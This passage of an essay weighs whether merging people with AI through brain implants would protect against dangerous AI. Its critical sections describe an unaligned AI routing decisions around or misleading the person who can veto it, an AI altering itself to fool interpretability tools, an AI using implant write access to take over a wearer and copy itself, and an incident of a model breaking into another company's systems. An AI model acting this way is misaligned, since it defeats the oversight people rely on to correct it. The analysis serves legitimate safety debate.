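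More advanced AI may well design better links, as supporters can point out. But if designing the link takes an AI better than human engineers, people who want the link as protection will have to live with that AI before they have the link. Participants in a workshop on neurotechnology and AI safety had a similar concern. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* calls it a major risk that the hardware may not be ready when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives.

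Measurements of human performance support Bostrom's view that the main limit is inside the brain. *The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person processes about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. The 10-bit figure is an average over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, as *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains. The billion-bit figure comes from the roughly 6 million cones in one eye, at about 270 bits per second each. Typing conveys only about 10 bits per second because a fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit, since the letters before it make it easy to guess.

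Tasks that use different parts of the body all turn out to be slow. If slow thumbs and tongues were the main obstacle, as Musk believes, these tasks should run at very different speeds. Scientific American reports that Zheng and Meister use the phrase "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind can engage in endless thoughts at once.

Most of the brain's computation may not consist of thoughts that a faster connection could convey. *Living Together* (2017) estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ operations per second but communicates at only about 100 bits per second. That ratio of 10¹⁶, compared with about 10 for a desktop computer, seems to favour Musk. However, Jiang gives the example of a skilled solver turning a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, while the nervous system does far more work on grip, finger position and small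 corrections. An implant that recorded all of this activity would produce much more data but hardly any more decisions.

Jiang leaves open the possibility of a faster inner stream of plans or ideas, because all the existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains at first, especially when they bypass damaged nerves or predict a user's next word. Later gains would shrink, because the user still has to form each intention and confirm that the decoder got it right.

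Even the implant maker Paradromics accepts much of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, on the company's website, Angle grants that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second. *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, also from Paradromics, argues for high data rates on the grounds that a device needs a lot of neural data to decode accurately what someone is trying to say or do. That is a good reason for a paralysed patient to want more electrodes, but the extra electrodes wouldn't make anyone think faster.

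### Why the hybrid might fall behind

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that people won't merge with AI by default. He writes that humans have never merged with their tools, and not only for lack of technology. Surgeons could implant swords or guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. He also distinguishes a merge from an interface, which would let someone think "add 7 + 5" and get the answer but would not be much better than a calculator in their hand. A real merge would mean rewiring every part of a person's brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still theirs.

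The claim about tools is too strong. Plenty of people are glad to have pacemakers or cochlear implants. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (2007), discusses a view of enhancement in which a new interface literally extends the person who uses it. If that view is right, a person could merge with a device without much rewiring. But a pacemaker, unlike a gun, has to be inside the body to work, and Alexander's examples do suggest that people leave a tool outside the body when it works just as well there.

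He also expects a combination of human and AI to become worse than AI alone. In chess, teams of people and computers had an advantage over computers alone for about ten years. He accepts that AI in general might bring a similar period, but he thinks it will have ended by the time anyone can build a true merge. In the very far future, some eccentric rich people might merge anyway and end up slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

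The roboticist Michael Milford, replying to Musk in The Conversation, asks what the brain would contribute. At first it could fill gaps in the software, such as decisions that depend on context. Milford imagines an airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces and warns of possible threats. Image-recognition software can go badly wrong when less than 1 per cent of a picture changes, and a criminal might exploit this. The guard might not fall for the same trick, so a human check would be useful. But it is much less clear what a person could check if the machine's conclusions drew on more data than any brain can comprehend. Milford thinks there may eventually be less reason to include people at all, as technology outpaces the development of the brain "by a million to one". He gives no calculation for that number, but his argument works with a much smaller one.

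Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist, is more definite. *On Controllability of AI* describes several ways of controlling an AI such as a self-driving car, from having it obey orders literally to letting it ignore them and do what it thinks is good for its owner. Another is a cyborg, which combines the human and the AI in one entity. Yampolskiy accepts that cyborgs may do well while their AI has only narrow abilities. But as the AI improves and the brain stays the same, he expects the human part to become "nothing but a bottleneck" and to lose its place in the system, explicitly or implicitly.

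An implicit loss of control might be hard to notice. A person could keep the right to approve every decision but approve them all because they no longer understood any of them well enough to object.

Musk and Ball would answer that the person's job is to choose the goals. Competition could still force the person out, because systems with no human part might outperform those that have one, as niplav notes. Governments could in principle prevent this by reserving certain decisions for people. But such a rule would hold AI back, and Musk and McConaghy favour merging partly because they don't believe anyone can do that.

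Genetic enhancement or uploading (copying a mind into a computer) could invalidate Yampolskiy's assumption that the brain stays the same. He mentions both in a footnote and says they would replace humanity with essentially a different species. Kurzweil and McConaghy, however, would still consider the result the same people.

### How long an advantage would last

In niplav's view, an implant offers only a constant advantage over AI that keeps improving. If it makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the gain is gone once the AI is twice as capable. More generally, suppose the link multiplies a person's effectiveness by *b* and AI capability doubles every *d* months. The gain then lasts for

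$$t = d \log_2 b$$

months. A tenfold gain lasts for about 3.3 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 3.3 times is about 10. The doubling times in this table are only illustrations.

| Gain from the link | Doublings of AI that cancel it | If AI doubles every 6 months | If AI doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 20 months | 6.6 years |
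| 1,000 times | 10 | 5 years | 20 years |

By the same arithmetic, the later the link arrives, the more it would have to add. Suppose AI matches unaided people five years before the link becomes available. If AI's effectiveness doubles every six months, it will have doubled ten times by then, and the link would have to make people about a thousand times more effective just to catch up.

This argument needs a single scale for measuring both people and AI, and nobody has a good one. It also assumes that supervising an AI gets harder in proportion to the AI's capability. An AI that became twice as good at chemistry might be no harder to supervise, while one that became slightly better at deception might be much harder. Finally, it assumes that AI capability keeps doubling. If it stopped after five doublings, a link that made people more than 32 times as effective would keep some of its advantage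 permanently.

The calculation also changes if the link improves along with AI, which is plausible, since better AI could mean better decoders for implants that people already have. If the link's effectiveness doubles every *e* months, and *e* is longer than *d*, the gain lasts for

$$t = \frac{\log_2 b}{\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{e}}$$

months. With a tenfold gain at the start, AI that doubles every six months and a link that doubles every twelve, people stay ahead for 40 months instead of 20. If the link improves at least as fast as AI, they never lose the advantage.

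But the brain may not allow the link to go on improving like that. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models AI ability as

$$\Phi_{AI}(t) = \Phi_{AI}(0)\,e^{kt},$$

where *k* is the growth rate, and lets a person add as much outside computing power as they like through an implant. Kitamura assumes that the thinking which makes a decision truly the person's own has to happen in their brain. The brain can exchange only so much information with the machine, so there is a ceiling on what the person can genuinely consent to, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura concludes that an implant alone can't compete with advanced AI, and considers adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the ceiling but might alter the person's identity. Anyone who counts the machine as part of the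 person will reject the assumption, and the ceiling goes with it.

The people who build AI could use implants too, as niplav points out. If implants made them work faster, *d* would shrink, and everyone else's gain would run out sooner.

### Steering without keeping up

The constant-factor argument matters less if the person only chooses the goals, because that job need not grow as fast as the AI does. In the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?*, a researcher imagines an operation in which one AI system manages the anaesthetic and another moves the scalpel, while a human says where the tumour is and tells them to take it out. Computers would supply the information for such decisions and handle the details. The researcher doesn't think running everything through people would work, because they aren't very good at high-bandwidth input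 and output.

But this kind of steering doesn't require an implant, since a surgeon can point at a tumour and speak. niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can probably check and correct an AI in all the ways that someone with an implant can.

An implant might be more useful for judgements that people struggle to put into words. niplav imagines a wearer rating possible outcomes so that the AI can aim for the ones they like best, or following the AI's reasoning as it happens and noticing when it goes wrong. A decoder might pick up a reaction the wearer would never have bothered to type, like Bashkansky's confusion at her graph. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised a rough estimate of the value of such research by a factor of about 1.5, but still considered other work more promising, especially research into what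 happens inside AI systems.

Steering also requires some understanding of what the AI is doing. A surgeon knows what a tumour is and can see afterwards whether it has gone, but a superintelligence might rely on ideas that no human has. niplav expects translating those ideas into human concepts to become a separate bottleneck. An AI that could explain itself well would help, but it isn't obvious why people would need an implant to receive the explanation when they could see or hear it.

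## The case that merging creates new ways to fail

Some critics would advise against relying on the link even if it worked, arrived in time and left the human part something useful to do. They argue that joining a person to an AI doesn't make the AI safe, and that the connection would expose the wearer and society to dangers that a separate machine would not.

### Why a merge doesn't solve alignment

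niplav argues that merging can't be what keeps an AI under control. An AI that is already aligned does what people want whether or not anyone has an implant, so its safety doesn't depend on the merge. An AI that isn't aligned has a reason to get rid of the person joined to it. That person can overrule its plans or change its goals, and it will achieve more of what it is aiming for once they can't.

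Getting rid of the person need not mean killing them. The AI could route its decisions around them, or give them a misleading account of its plans so that they never object. A simple inequality shows when it would gain by doing so. Let *V* be the value of a plan by the AI's own measure, *q* the chance that the person blocks it, *h* the value of the person's help, and *c* the cost of removing them, including the risk that someone notices and shuts the AI down. Removal pays if

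$$qV > h + c.$$

While the AI is weak, it may depend on human judgement, which makes *h* large. As it improves, *h* shrinks, and *V* grows because the AI can attempt more. The person is therefore safest in the early years, when people least need protection from AI.

This reasoning assumes that the AI is a maximiser, a system that always picks the action it expects to achieve most of its goal. niplav states this assumption and makes it because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. That makes the assumption convenient, but it doesn't show what kind of AI companies will build. niplav accepts that merging might help with an AI that wasn't a maximiser.

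Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, trace the theoretical case for the assumption to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom, who argue that some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal. An agent that breaks the rules of rational economic behaviour also leaves openings for other agents to exploit. An AI that understood this and wanted to act efficiently would modify itself to follow the rules more closely, and so become more like a maximiser than its designers made it. But Sotala and Yampolskiy think the right design might partly avoid these tendencies, and the argument is weaker for an AI that can't rewrite itself.

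niplav describes one design that might escape the problem. The AI would plan only for the short term, and a person with an implant would do the long-term planning in its place. Such an AI would have less to gain from removing the planner, because it wouldn't be pursuing any distant goal that the planner could block. Someone would still have to make sure that it really was short-sighted, though, which is an alignment problem in itself.

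The critics' argument requires only an AI that sometimes finds the person's veto in the way of a task and can get past it, not a perfect maximiser. Nobody had shown that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was a maximiser of anything. One incident can't establish how a merged system would behave, but it suggests that an AI can get through a barrier without being a maximiser.

The argument is weaker where it treats alignment as all or nothing. An AI might understand most of what its user wants and go wrong only in unfamiliar situations. A merged user who followed its reasoning as it happened might catch the mistake early and so help to align the AI. This works only if the AI accepts correction, which is already a large part of being aligned. Merging could plausibly improve an AI that was nearly safe, but it is hard to see how it would protect anyone from an AI that resisted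 correction.

An AI could also be perfectly aligned with its owner and dangerous to everyone else. Musk responds to that problem with the hope that billions of people will each have an AI extension and so keep one another in check. niplav's argument doesn't count against that hope.

### What an unsafe AI could do with write access

An AI confined to a computer, without robots or factories, can affect the world only through people, who can refuse to help. niplav argues that write access to a brain weakens this protection, because the AI might take control of the implant's wearer and use them to start more copies of itself on more powerful computers or ones with access to manufacturing.

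Restricting the link to a few bits and one small region of the brain might not prevent this. niplav points out that the brain isn't modular, so a disturbance in one place can have effects elsewhere. Humans also have some resistance to manipulation by speech because their ancestors were often around people who tried to manipulate them, but that history didn't prepare the brain for an opponent that could stimulate its neurons.

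niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience and offers no experiment to support this. Today's stimulators are also far too crude to make someone carry out a plan. But they are equally far from what the merge requires. If a link could place an AI's reasoning in its wearer's mind as a thought, it could probably place a bad reason there too. Engineers could make the link safer by letting it write less, and then it would do less of what Kurzweil and Musk want it for.

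A read-only implant removes this danger, although it might help the AI learn about human psychology faster. The AI could still manipulate people through their eyes and ears. niplav gives the example of a person who uses software tools to look inside an AI. If the AI understood both the tools and the person, it could alter itself so that the tools displayed something misleading, such as signs that it was suffering because people kept it confined. This could happen to someone without an implant, using an ordinary screen. The extra risk from write access is therefore the difference between what an AI could do to a brain directly and what it could already do by persuasion, and nobody knows how large that difference is.

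Write access would also undermine niplav's idea of having the wearer rate outcomes for the AI. An AI that could alter the wearer's brain could get a high rating by making the wearer easier to please instead of producing a better outcome. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the same worry about AI in general, that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might change people's brains to make their desires as easy as possible to satisfy. The AI wouldn't have to be hostile, and the wearer might be delighted with the result. Human attackers could misuse the same access, and even well-meant stimulation could make it unclear whether the wearer's thoughts are their own.

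### Brain surveillance and permanent dictatorship

A government could use implants against its citizens even if every AI followed its instructions. In *A new x-risk factor*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat either to humanity's survival or to nearly all of its future potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a risk of the second kind, even if it killed nobody. Rafferty thinks cochlear implants, however, are very unlikely to add to the danger.

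Dictators have always found it hard to identify people who hide their opinions. Rafferty (2021), a later version in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, describes how read access to brains could expose a party member who has never spoken a disloyal word. With write access, a regime could also punish a forbidden thought with pain while the person was still thinking it, or stimulate affection for the leader and suppress anger at the state. It could even implant a captured dissident, who would then loyally lead the police to the others. As evidence that this isn't pure fantasy, Rafferty cites work since the 1960s in which electrical stimulation triggered or suppressed emotions, and an experiment in which a consumer headset was used to detect that people had seen a face they couldn't consciously remember.

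Totalitarian states have fallen because enemies conquered them or their own people turned against them. Nuclear weapons deter conquest, and Rafferty expects brain implants to prevent revolt. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, as they do now, but no dictatorship would become a democracy again, so eventually every free country would fall.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose that each year a democracy has a chance *p* of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship a chance *q* of becoming a democracy. Over the long run, the share of countries that are democracies settles at

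$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, two thirds of countries are democracies. If implants cut *q* to 0.01 per cent, the share falls to about 2 per cent, and half of that fall takes less than 140 years. So dictatorships don't have to be immortal for Rafferty's argument to work. But the result depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*, so if free countries also became a hundred times less likely to collapse, the share would return to two thirds. A commenter on the 2020 essay suggested that the technology might help prevent such collapses, for instance by letting a country check that its security forces meant their oaths to the constitution. National leaders could also use it to prove to one another that they had no secret weapons or AI programmes.

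In the 2020 essay, Rafferty estimates the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops the technology and it becomes popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use it to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarian rule spreads around the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
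| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | about 0.9% | about 5.4% |

These are guesses, and the journal version leaves them out. The third step matters most, because it has the smallest number and little evidence behind it. The number for the first step may be too high for the mind-reading a dictator would want. In a 2011 survey that Rafferty cites, 64 per cent of researchers expected prostheses controlled by brain-computer interfaces to be on the market within ten years. Rafferty reports that they still weren't when nearly all of that time had passed. Decoders also typically learn from a user who cooperates by imagining movements on request, which a dissident would have good reason to refuse. Causing pain requires much less understanding of the brain than reading thoughts does.

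Voluntary merging would pay for the research and make the devices cheap, which would make it easier for a dictator to implant people by force. A dictator could do so whatever free countries decided, but if a free country that had embraced merging later turned authoritarian, millions of its people would already have implants. Companies could also exploit data from the implants, a danger that *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) describes.

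Rafferty considers several defences without much confidence in any of them. Treaties and social stigma might restrict implants to medical use, as they have discouraged land mines, but governments often abandon such limits in a crisis. Good read-only headsets might satisfy consumers or make them want more. Electromagnetic pulses could disable the implants and free the people wearing them. This would work better for a population that was only under surveillance than for a merged one, because destroying the link would cripple people who did most of their thinking through it.

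### Competition to hand over more thinking

Even without a dictator, competition might lead people to give up control of their thinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy review an argument by Bostrom in which people hand over some of their skills to external software modules. Some modules might change their users' values while making them much more effective. Anyone who refused such modules would fall behind, and those who accepted them would eventually dominate the world. If the modules weren't conscious and took over nearly all of their users' thinking, the users might eventually experience nothing.

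A small advantage would be enough, given time. Suppose that people who accept value-altering modules hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and that their share grows relative to everyone else's by 10 per cent a year. They will hold half of the world's wealth after about 48 years, since 1.1 to the power of 48 is close to 99. This would happen even if nobody changed their mind, and it would happen sooner if others started copying the successful group, as Phoenix expects office workers to do with implants.

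Most of the arguments in the review concern uploads, though, and carry over only partly to implants. An employer could copy a hard-working uploaded mind, and delete and replace it at will. The economist Robin Hanson argues that after enough copying, most uploads would descend from minds that didn't object to being copied or deleted. People with implants can't be copied, so selection among them would have to work through hiring, wages and imitation, which are slower and give governments more chance to intervene.

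The type of technology matters as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that an artificial extension built on the same principles as the brain, and gradually integrated with it, might leave a person roughly human with their values intact. Software that worked very differently from a brain could lead to what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". AI models in the cloud, as companies build them now, seem closer to the second type.

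Sotala and Yampolskiy don't reject merging either. They observe that each generation's values differ from those of the one before, and they list merging with machines among the promising medium-term responses. They prefer uploading to other ways of merging, because a partly biological brain would still hold its owner back. They report that Kurzweil, too, once expected a direct link between brains and computers to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. After that, anyone who wanted to stay competitive would be under pressure to replace the biological part as well.

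### Schneider's global brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks that people may be joining a larger system without deciding to. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This includes superintelligence, but also "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some things and fall short of them at others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, a network spread across the internet that adapts as a whole and includes, or works with, the leading apps and search engines.
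3. People become nodes of this network that both send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first premise is already true, because today's chatbots are savants. She also accepts the third, since people who use social media supply data to algorithms that then influence what they feel and believe. She is unsure about the second, but expects it to come true within five to ten years if present trends continue. Brain implants are only one way to become a node, and she thinks it is too early to say whether healthy people will adopt them.

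Schneider's greatest worry is that nobody would be in charge. Companies test and correct their own AI products, but a network of competing companies' products could behave in ways that none of them intended. Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem, and compares a company that studies only its own chatbot to someone trying to explain a flock by looking at one bird. A person connected to such a network might not know where it began or ended, or how many networks they belonged to. She also notes that parts tend to lose freedom when they combine into a more complex whole, as cells did when they formed multicellular organisms.

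Schneider's evidence that harmful behaviour would emerge is thin. One example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over the other team. The game shows that agents can find strategies nobody taught them, but it is weak evidence that a worldwide network would develop its own aims. The second premise is also difficult to test, because Schneider allows that a global brain might already exist, hidden in secret government systems.

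She doesn't think a global brain is bad in itself. It might warn of natural disasters and disease outbreaks, though the same sensors could serve a surveillance state. If phones are enough to make people part of the network, refusing an implant wouldn't keep anyone out of it, but an implant would make the connection closer and harder to break.

Schneider's argument challenges Musk's belief that merging would spread power. If everyone's AI extensions ran on a few connected systems, the extensions might act more like parts of one machine than like billions of independent checks. Sotala and Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2015 against an older, more hopeful theory of the global brain. They wrote that AI might come to make up most of such a brain and then do things that the human parts didn't agree with.

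### How a merge could cancel out its own benefit

A safeguard that often fails can still be worth having, provided that it doesn't weaken the others. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that a merge protects people only if five things go right: the link carries enough information, it arrives in time, the human part still matters, the AI doesn't get around that part, and no company or state abuses its control. If each has a 70 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

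$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

Suppose another safeguard, such as ordinary alignment research, works half the time. People are safe if at least one of the two works.

| | Chance that the merge works | Chance that the other safeguard works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other safeguard alone | none | 50% | 50% |
| Merge added | 17% | 50% | 58% |
| Merge added, other safeguard weakened | 17% | 40% | 50% |

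The merge adds 8 percentage points if it doesn't affect the other safeguard, but lowering that safeguard's chance of success by 10 points would cancel the gain. Work on implants might lower that chance by taking money and researchers away from alignment, which niplav counts as a cost even if implants do some good. Write access might also help an AI escape confinement, or people might relax their other precautions because they believe the merge will protect them.

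The example also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven alignment techniques and seven ways in which they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Layers of protection help only to the extent that one holds when another gives way, and if every layer failed under the same conditions, extra layers would add nothing. For the merge, the number that matters is *r*, the chance that it works *given that the other safeguard has failed*. The total is then

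$$0.5 + 0.5r.$$

If the two safeguards are independent, *r* is 17 per cent and the total is 58 per cent. If the merge worked only when the other safeguard also worked, *r* would be zero and the total would stay at 50 per cent. If it worked only when the other safeguard failed, the total would be 67 per cent. If niplav is right, *r* is probably low when the other safeguard is alignment research, because a merge is most likely to go wrong when the AI is unaligned.

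Correlation among the merge's own five conditions would have the opposite effect. Better AI might both improve the decoders and make the link available sooner, so meeting one condition would make meeting another more likely. If the five always succeeded or failed together, the merge would work 70 per cent of the time instead of 17. Critics can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as independent, so the 17 per cent figure shouldn't count for much without evidence that these conditions are independent.

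### The risk of refusing

Advocates can reply, as Musk and Phoenix both argue, that staying separate is also dangerous. In the example, people who rely on the other safeguard alone still have a 50% chance of disaster. Listing the ways a merge could fail is not enough to show whether people would be better off without one.

That complaint is fair, but it also applies to advocates who compare a successful merge with a separate AI that has turned on people. The comparison should assume the same AI for both options, at the same date and with the same chance of being aligned. If the money for implants would otherwise go to alignment research or to slowing AI down, the comparison should include what it could achieve there. It should also count harm to people who never chose an implant, since a permanent dictatorship would affect them too.

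People who wait can usually get an implant later, but those who come to depend on one may be unable to give it up. This favours waiting, unless unaided people would soon lose the power to choose. A society could reduce that danger by developing implants but delaying their general use, so that they would be available if other safeguards began to fail.

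## Views that accept implants only under conditions

Some writers would accept brain implants, or even merging with AI, but only after a long pause in AI development. Others would first require a lasting solution to alignment or a safer kind of device.

### Merging to buy time

Sotala and Yampolskiy classify merging as a medium-term response to dangerous AI, along with regulation, confining AI systems, and building AIs that only answer questions. They see more long-term promise in value learning, where an AI works out what people value and adopts it as its goal, and in AIs whose minds work much as human minds do.

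Cleverer people might keep up with AI and solve problems that now look hopeless, but they would also find it easier to invent dangerous technologies. Some authors in the survey therefore want to combine higher intelligence with moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives.

Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading to other kinds of enhancement partly because researchers could record everything an uploaded brain did and change any part of it without surgery. A team of uploaded safety researchers running, say, a hundred times faster than normal could do a century of thinking in a year. The team would also have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

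The advantage would probably be temporary. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify, but engineers have to keep AI software easy to modify to manage the project. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that AIs will eventually be able to outperform uploads in every field. Until then, uploads might help control unsafe AIs while people work out how to build safe ones.

It is also uncertain whether uploading could come first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Their analogy supports uploading, which copies a brain, but does little to support implants. An implant has to improve a living brain while keeping it healthy, which is much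 more like upgrading the bird.

For this plan to work, the enhancement has to arrive before AI gets out of control, and people have to use the extra time to solve alignment. The events of 2026 help a little with the timing. In July, researchers asked governments to prepare tools for slowing AI, which is close to the regulation that Sotala and Yampolskiy support, and leaders of some AI companies also called for a slower pace. If governments acted on this, a merge would not need to gain as much time, but it would still need a technology that nobody has.

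### Holding AI back until people are stronger

The transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan used to lecture often on connecting minds to the internet. In Newsweek, soon after Neuralink showed a patient playing chess with an implant, he wrote that it would make the most sense to limit AI until people could merge with it more safely, "hopefully as something like equals". He didn't expect this to happen, because China or Russia might develop superintelligence before democracies did. He also thought most healthy people would refuse an implant for fear that an AI would read or control their minds.

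Istvan therefore suggested using brain technology as a defence. People might shield their brains with Faraday cages, enclosures that block radio waves, or link millions of human minds without any AI. A Faraday cage would also cut off a wireless implant, and it wouldn't stop an AI from persuading someone through a screen. Linked minds might keep up with AI for longer, though Istvan concedes that an AI might corrupt the connection. He expects chips or headsets to replace phones by about 2050, so the pause he would have liked might need to last a quarter of a century.

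Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the danger of superintelligence, also want people to become smarter before anyone builds it. But they ask for much less enhancement than Kurzweil or Musk. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, explains that enhanced researchers would only have to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. "Build" here means designing something they understand, whereas companies now "grow" AI systems by training them and only partly understand the result.

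Enhancing researchers during the pause avoids the difficulty with Amdahl's law, because there would be no superintelligence for them to keep pace with. They could still be tempted to abuse their position, and a group might reward the wrong behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It* calls these problems tractable, provided the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start and their intelligence rises slowly.

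Many who favour this approach would rather use genetics than implants. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the main reason, which is that nature has already run seven billion experiments. Researchers can look for genetic variants that are more common in people with high IQs and combine them in a score,

$$S = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n,$$

where each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries and each *β* is the variant's estimated effect. Nobody has to know how the variants work. An implant that improved a healthy person's thinking would have no such examples to copy, so its makers would have to design the improvement themselves.

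The *Overview* also states that genetic variation explains more than seven of every ten IQ points. That kind of figure describes differences between people in a population, not how much of any one person's intelligence comes from their genes. It also doesn't show that changing an adult's genes would raise intelligence, since a variant that affects how the brain forms before birth may do nothing for someone who receives it at forty.

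Editing adults' genes would be faster if it worked. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* argues for trying it but admits that existing gene therapy can be excruciating and extremely expensive. It is also hard to get the editing molecules into enough brain cells, and they can damage DNA. Reprogenetics (choosing or altering genes before birth) avoids some of these problems but is slow, since a child conceived in 2026 is unlikely to be doing research before about 2050.

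An online *FAQ* responds to the objection that AI will arrive too soon for this to help. It argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and that people are still much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Developers may therefore still lack some of the ideas needed to build AI with general human abilities. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that such AI will arrive very soon, but it is weaker now because AI systems became much better at unfamiliar problems during 2026.

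Supporters of enhancement by either route need a pause lasting decades, and even drastic measures might not provide one. *A path to human autonomy* proposes putting the leading AI companies' researchers into a government project, and estimates that this would gain a couple of years, "maybe even three". It also argues that a ban on large training runs could backfire, because researchers who couldn't build bigger models would look for better algorithms instead.

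The essay advises "Don't merge, don't surrender", although it welcomes brain-computer interfaces. It proposes that people first restrict AI to obedient tools and use them to speed up brain research. Later, people would create digital people with human values, who could improve themselves as fast as an AI could and would have a head start on any rogue AI. The plan depends on the digital people keeping their values as they improve, and the essay acknowledges that competition could make them lose those values.

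The 2026 calls to slow down make a pause more likely than it was when Istvan dismissed the idea. But the researchers asked for tools to use if necessary, not for a stop that lasts until a new generation has grown up. A pause of two or three years could help people check AI systems more carefully, but it would be far too short for the plans that depend on enhancement.

### Adding brain tissue to the implant

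The brain tissue that Kitamura would add to raise the limit on genuine consent takes the form of organoids, small pieces that scientists grow from stem cells. The model treats the options as follows:

| Addition to the brain | Processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for genuine consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | No fixed limit | None | Limited by the natural brain |
| Organoid | No fixed limit | Rises with the amount of tissue | No fixed limit |
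| Both | No fixed limit | Lower than with an organoid alone | No fixed limit |

The argument for using both is short. Suppose that someone needs an amount *D* of extra capacity, and that an organoid supplies *T* of it and a machine supplies *M*. Then

$$T + M = D, \quad \text{so} \quad T < D.$$

The combination requires less new tissue than an organoid alone, which makes it safer under Kitamura's assumption that more new tissue means more risk to identity.

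But this compares the two options only at a single moment. In the model, AI improves exponentially and the machine can't raise the limit on consent. Someone who wanted their own judgement to keep up would have to go on adding tissue, with increasing risk, so using both would only delay the problem. The model also gives implants no identity risk because it counts only the risk from tissue. Anyone worried that software might change a person's values will find that hard to accept.

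Kitamura's comparison contains no experimental data and omits how quickly each technology might develop. Before anyone could follow its advice, researchers would have to show that an organoid can join a healthy human brain and improve its thinking. Slowing AI, as the 2026 calls for a slowdown propose, would give them more time but would not make the biology easier. Organoids might be useful sooner in the laboratory. *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* suggests using them to find out quickly what intelligence-related genes do, which could help supporters of genetic enhancement.

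### Using brain data to train a separate AI

Implants and headsets might help with alignment even if nobody merged with anything. niplav recommends a 2021 essay by Robbo that divides the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces into three:

| Use | What the device would do | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Improve a person's own thinking or senses | Read and write |
| Merge | Join a person and an AI in one system | Read and write |
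| Alignment aid | Record a person's reactions so that a separate AI can learn from them | Read only |

Companies already train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. An alignment aid would add brain recordings to those choices, roughly like this:

1. Volunteers read an AI's answers while a device records their brain activity. For some of the answers they also report how they feel, such as whether they approve or are disgusted.
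2. A decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which reports.
3. The decoder estimates the volunteers' reactions to the answers they didn't report on.
4. A second model learns to predict those reactions from the text alone, so that it can judge new answers without anyone wearing the device.
5. Developers train the AI to give answers that the second model scores highly.

In the fourth step, developers could train the second model to keep a combined error small:

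$$L = L_{\text{choices}} + \lambda L_{\text{brain}}.$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts people's choices, and the second how badly it predicts their brain activity. The number *λ* sets how much the brain data count. If *λ* is zero, the method is ordinary training on choices.

*WBE and DRL* calls recordings used like this "side data". In its simpler example, a model that learns where people look while they drive or play a video game doesn't have to discover from scratch which parts of the scene are important. Brain recordings could likewise show why someone rejected an answer, while a click shows only that they did. Thorsten Zander, a professor who co-founded a company in this field, makes a similar case in the podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*. His devices are non-invasive and read a user's mental state without needing a command.

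The quantity of data could make up for some of its poor quality. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If a decoder is right 75 per cent of the time about whether someone approves, each reading carries at most

$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

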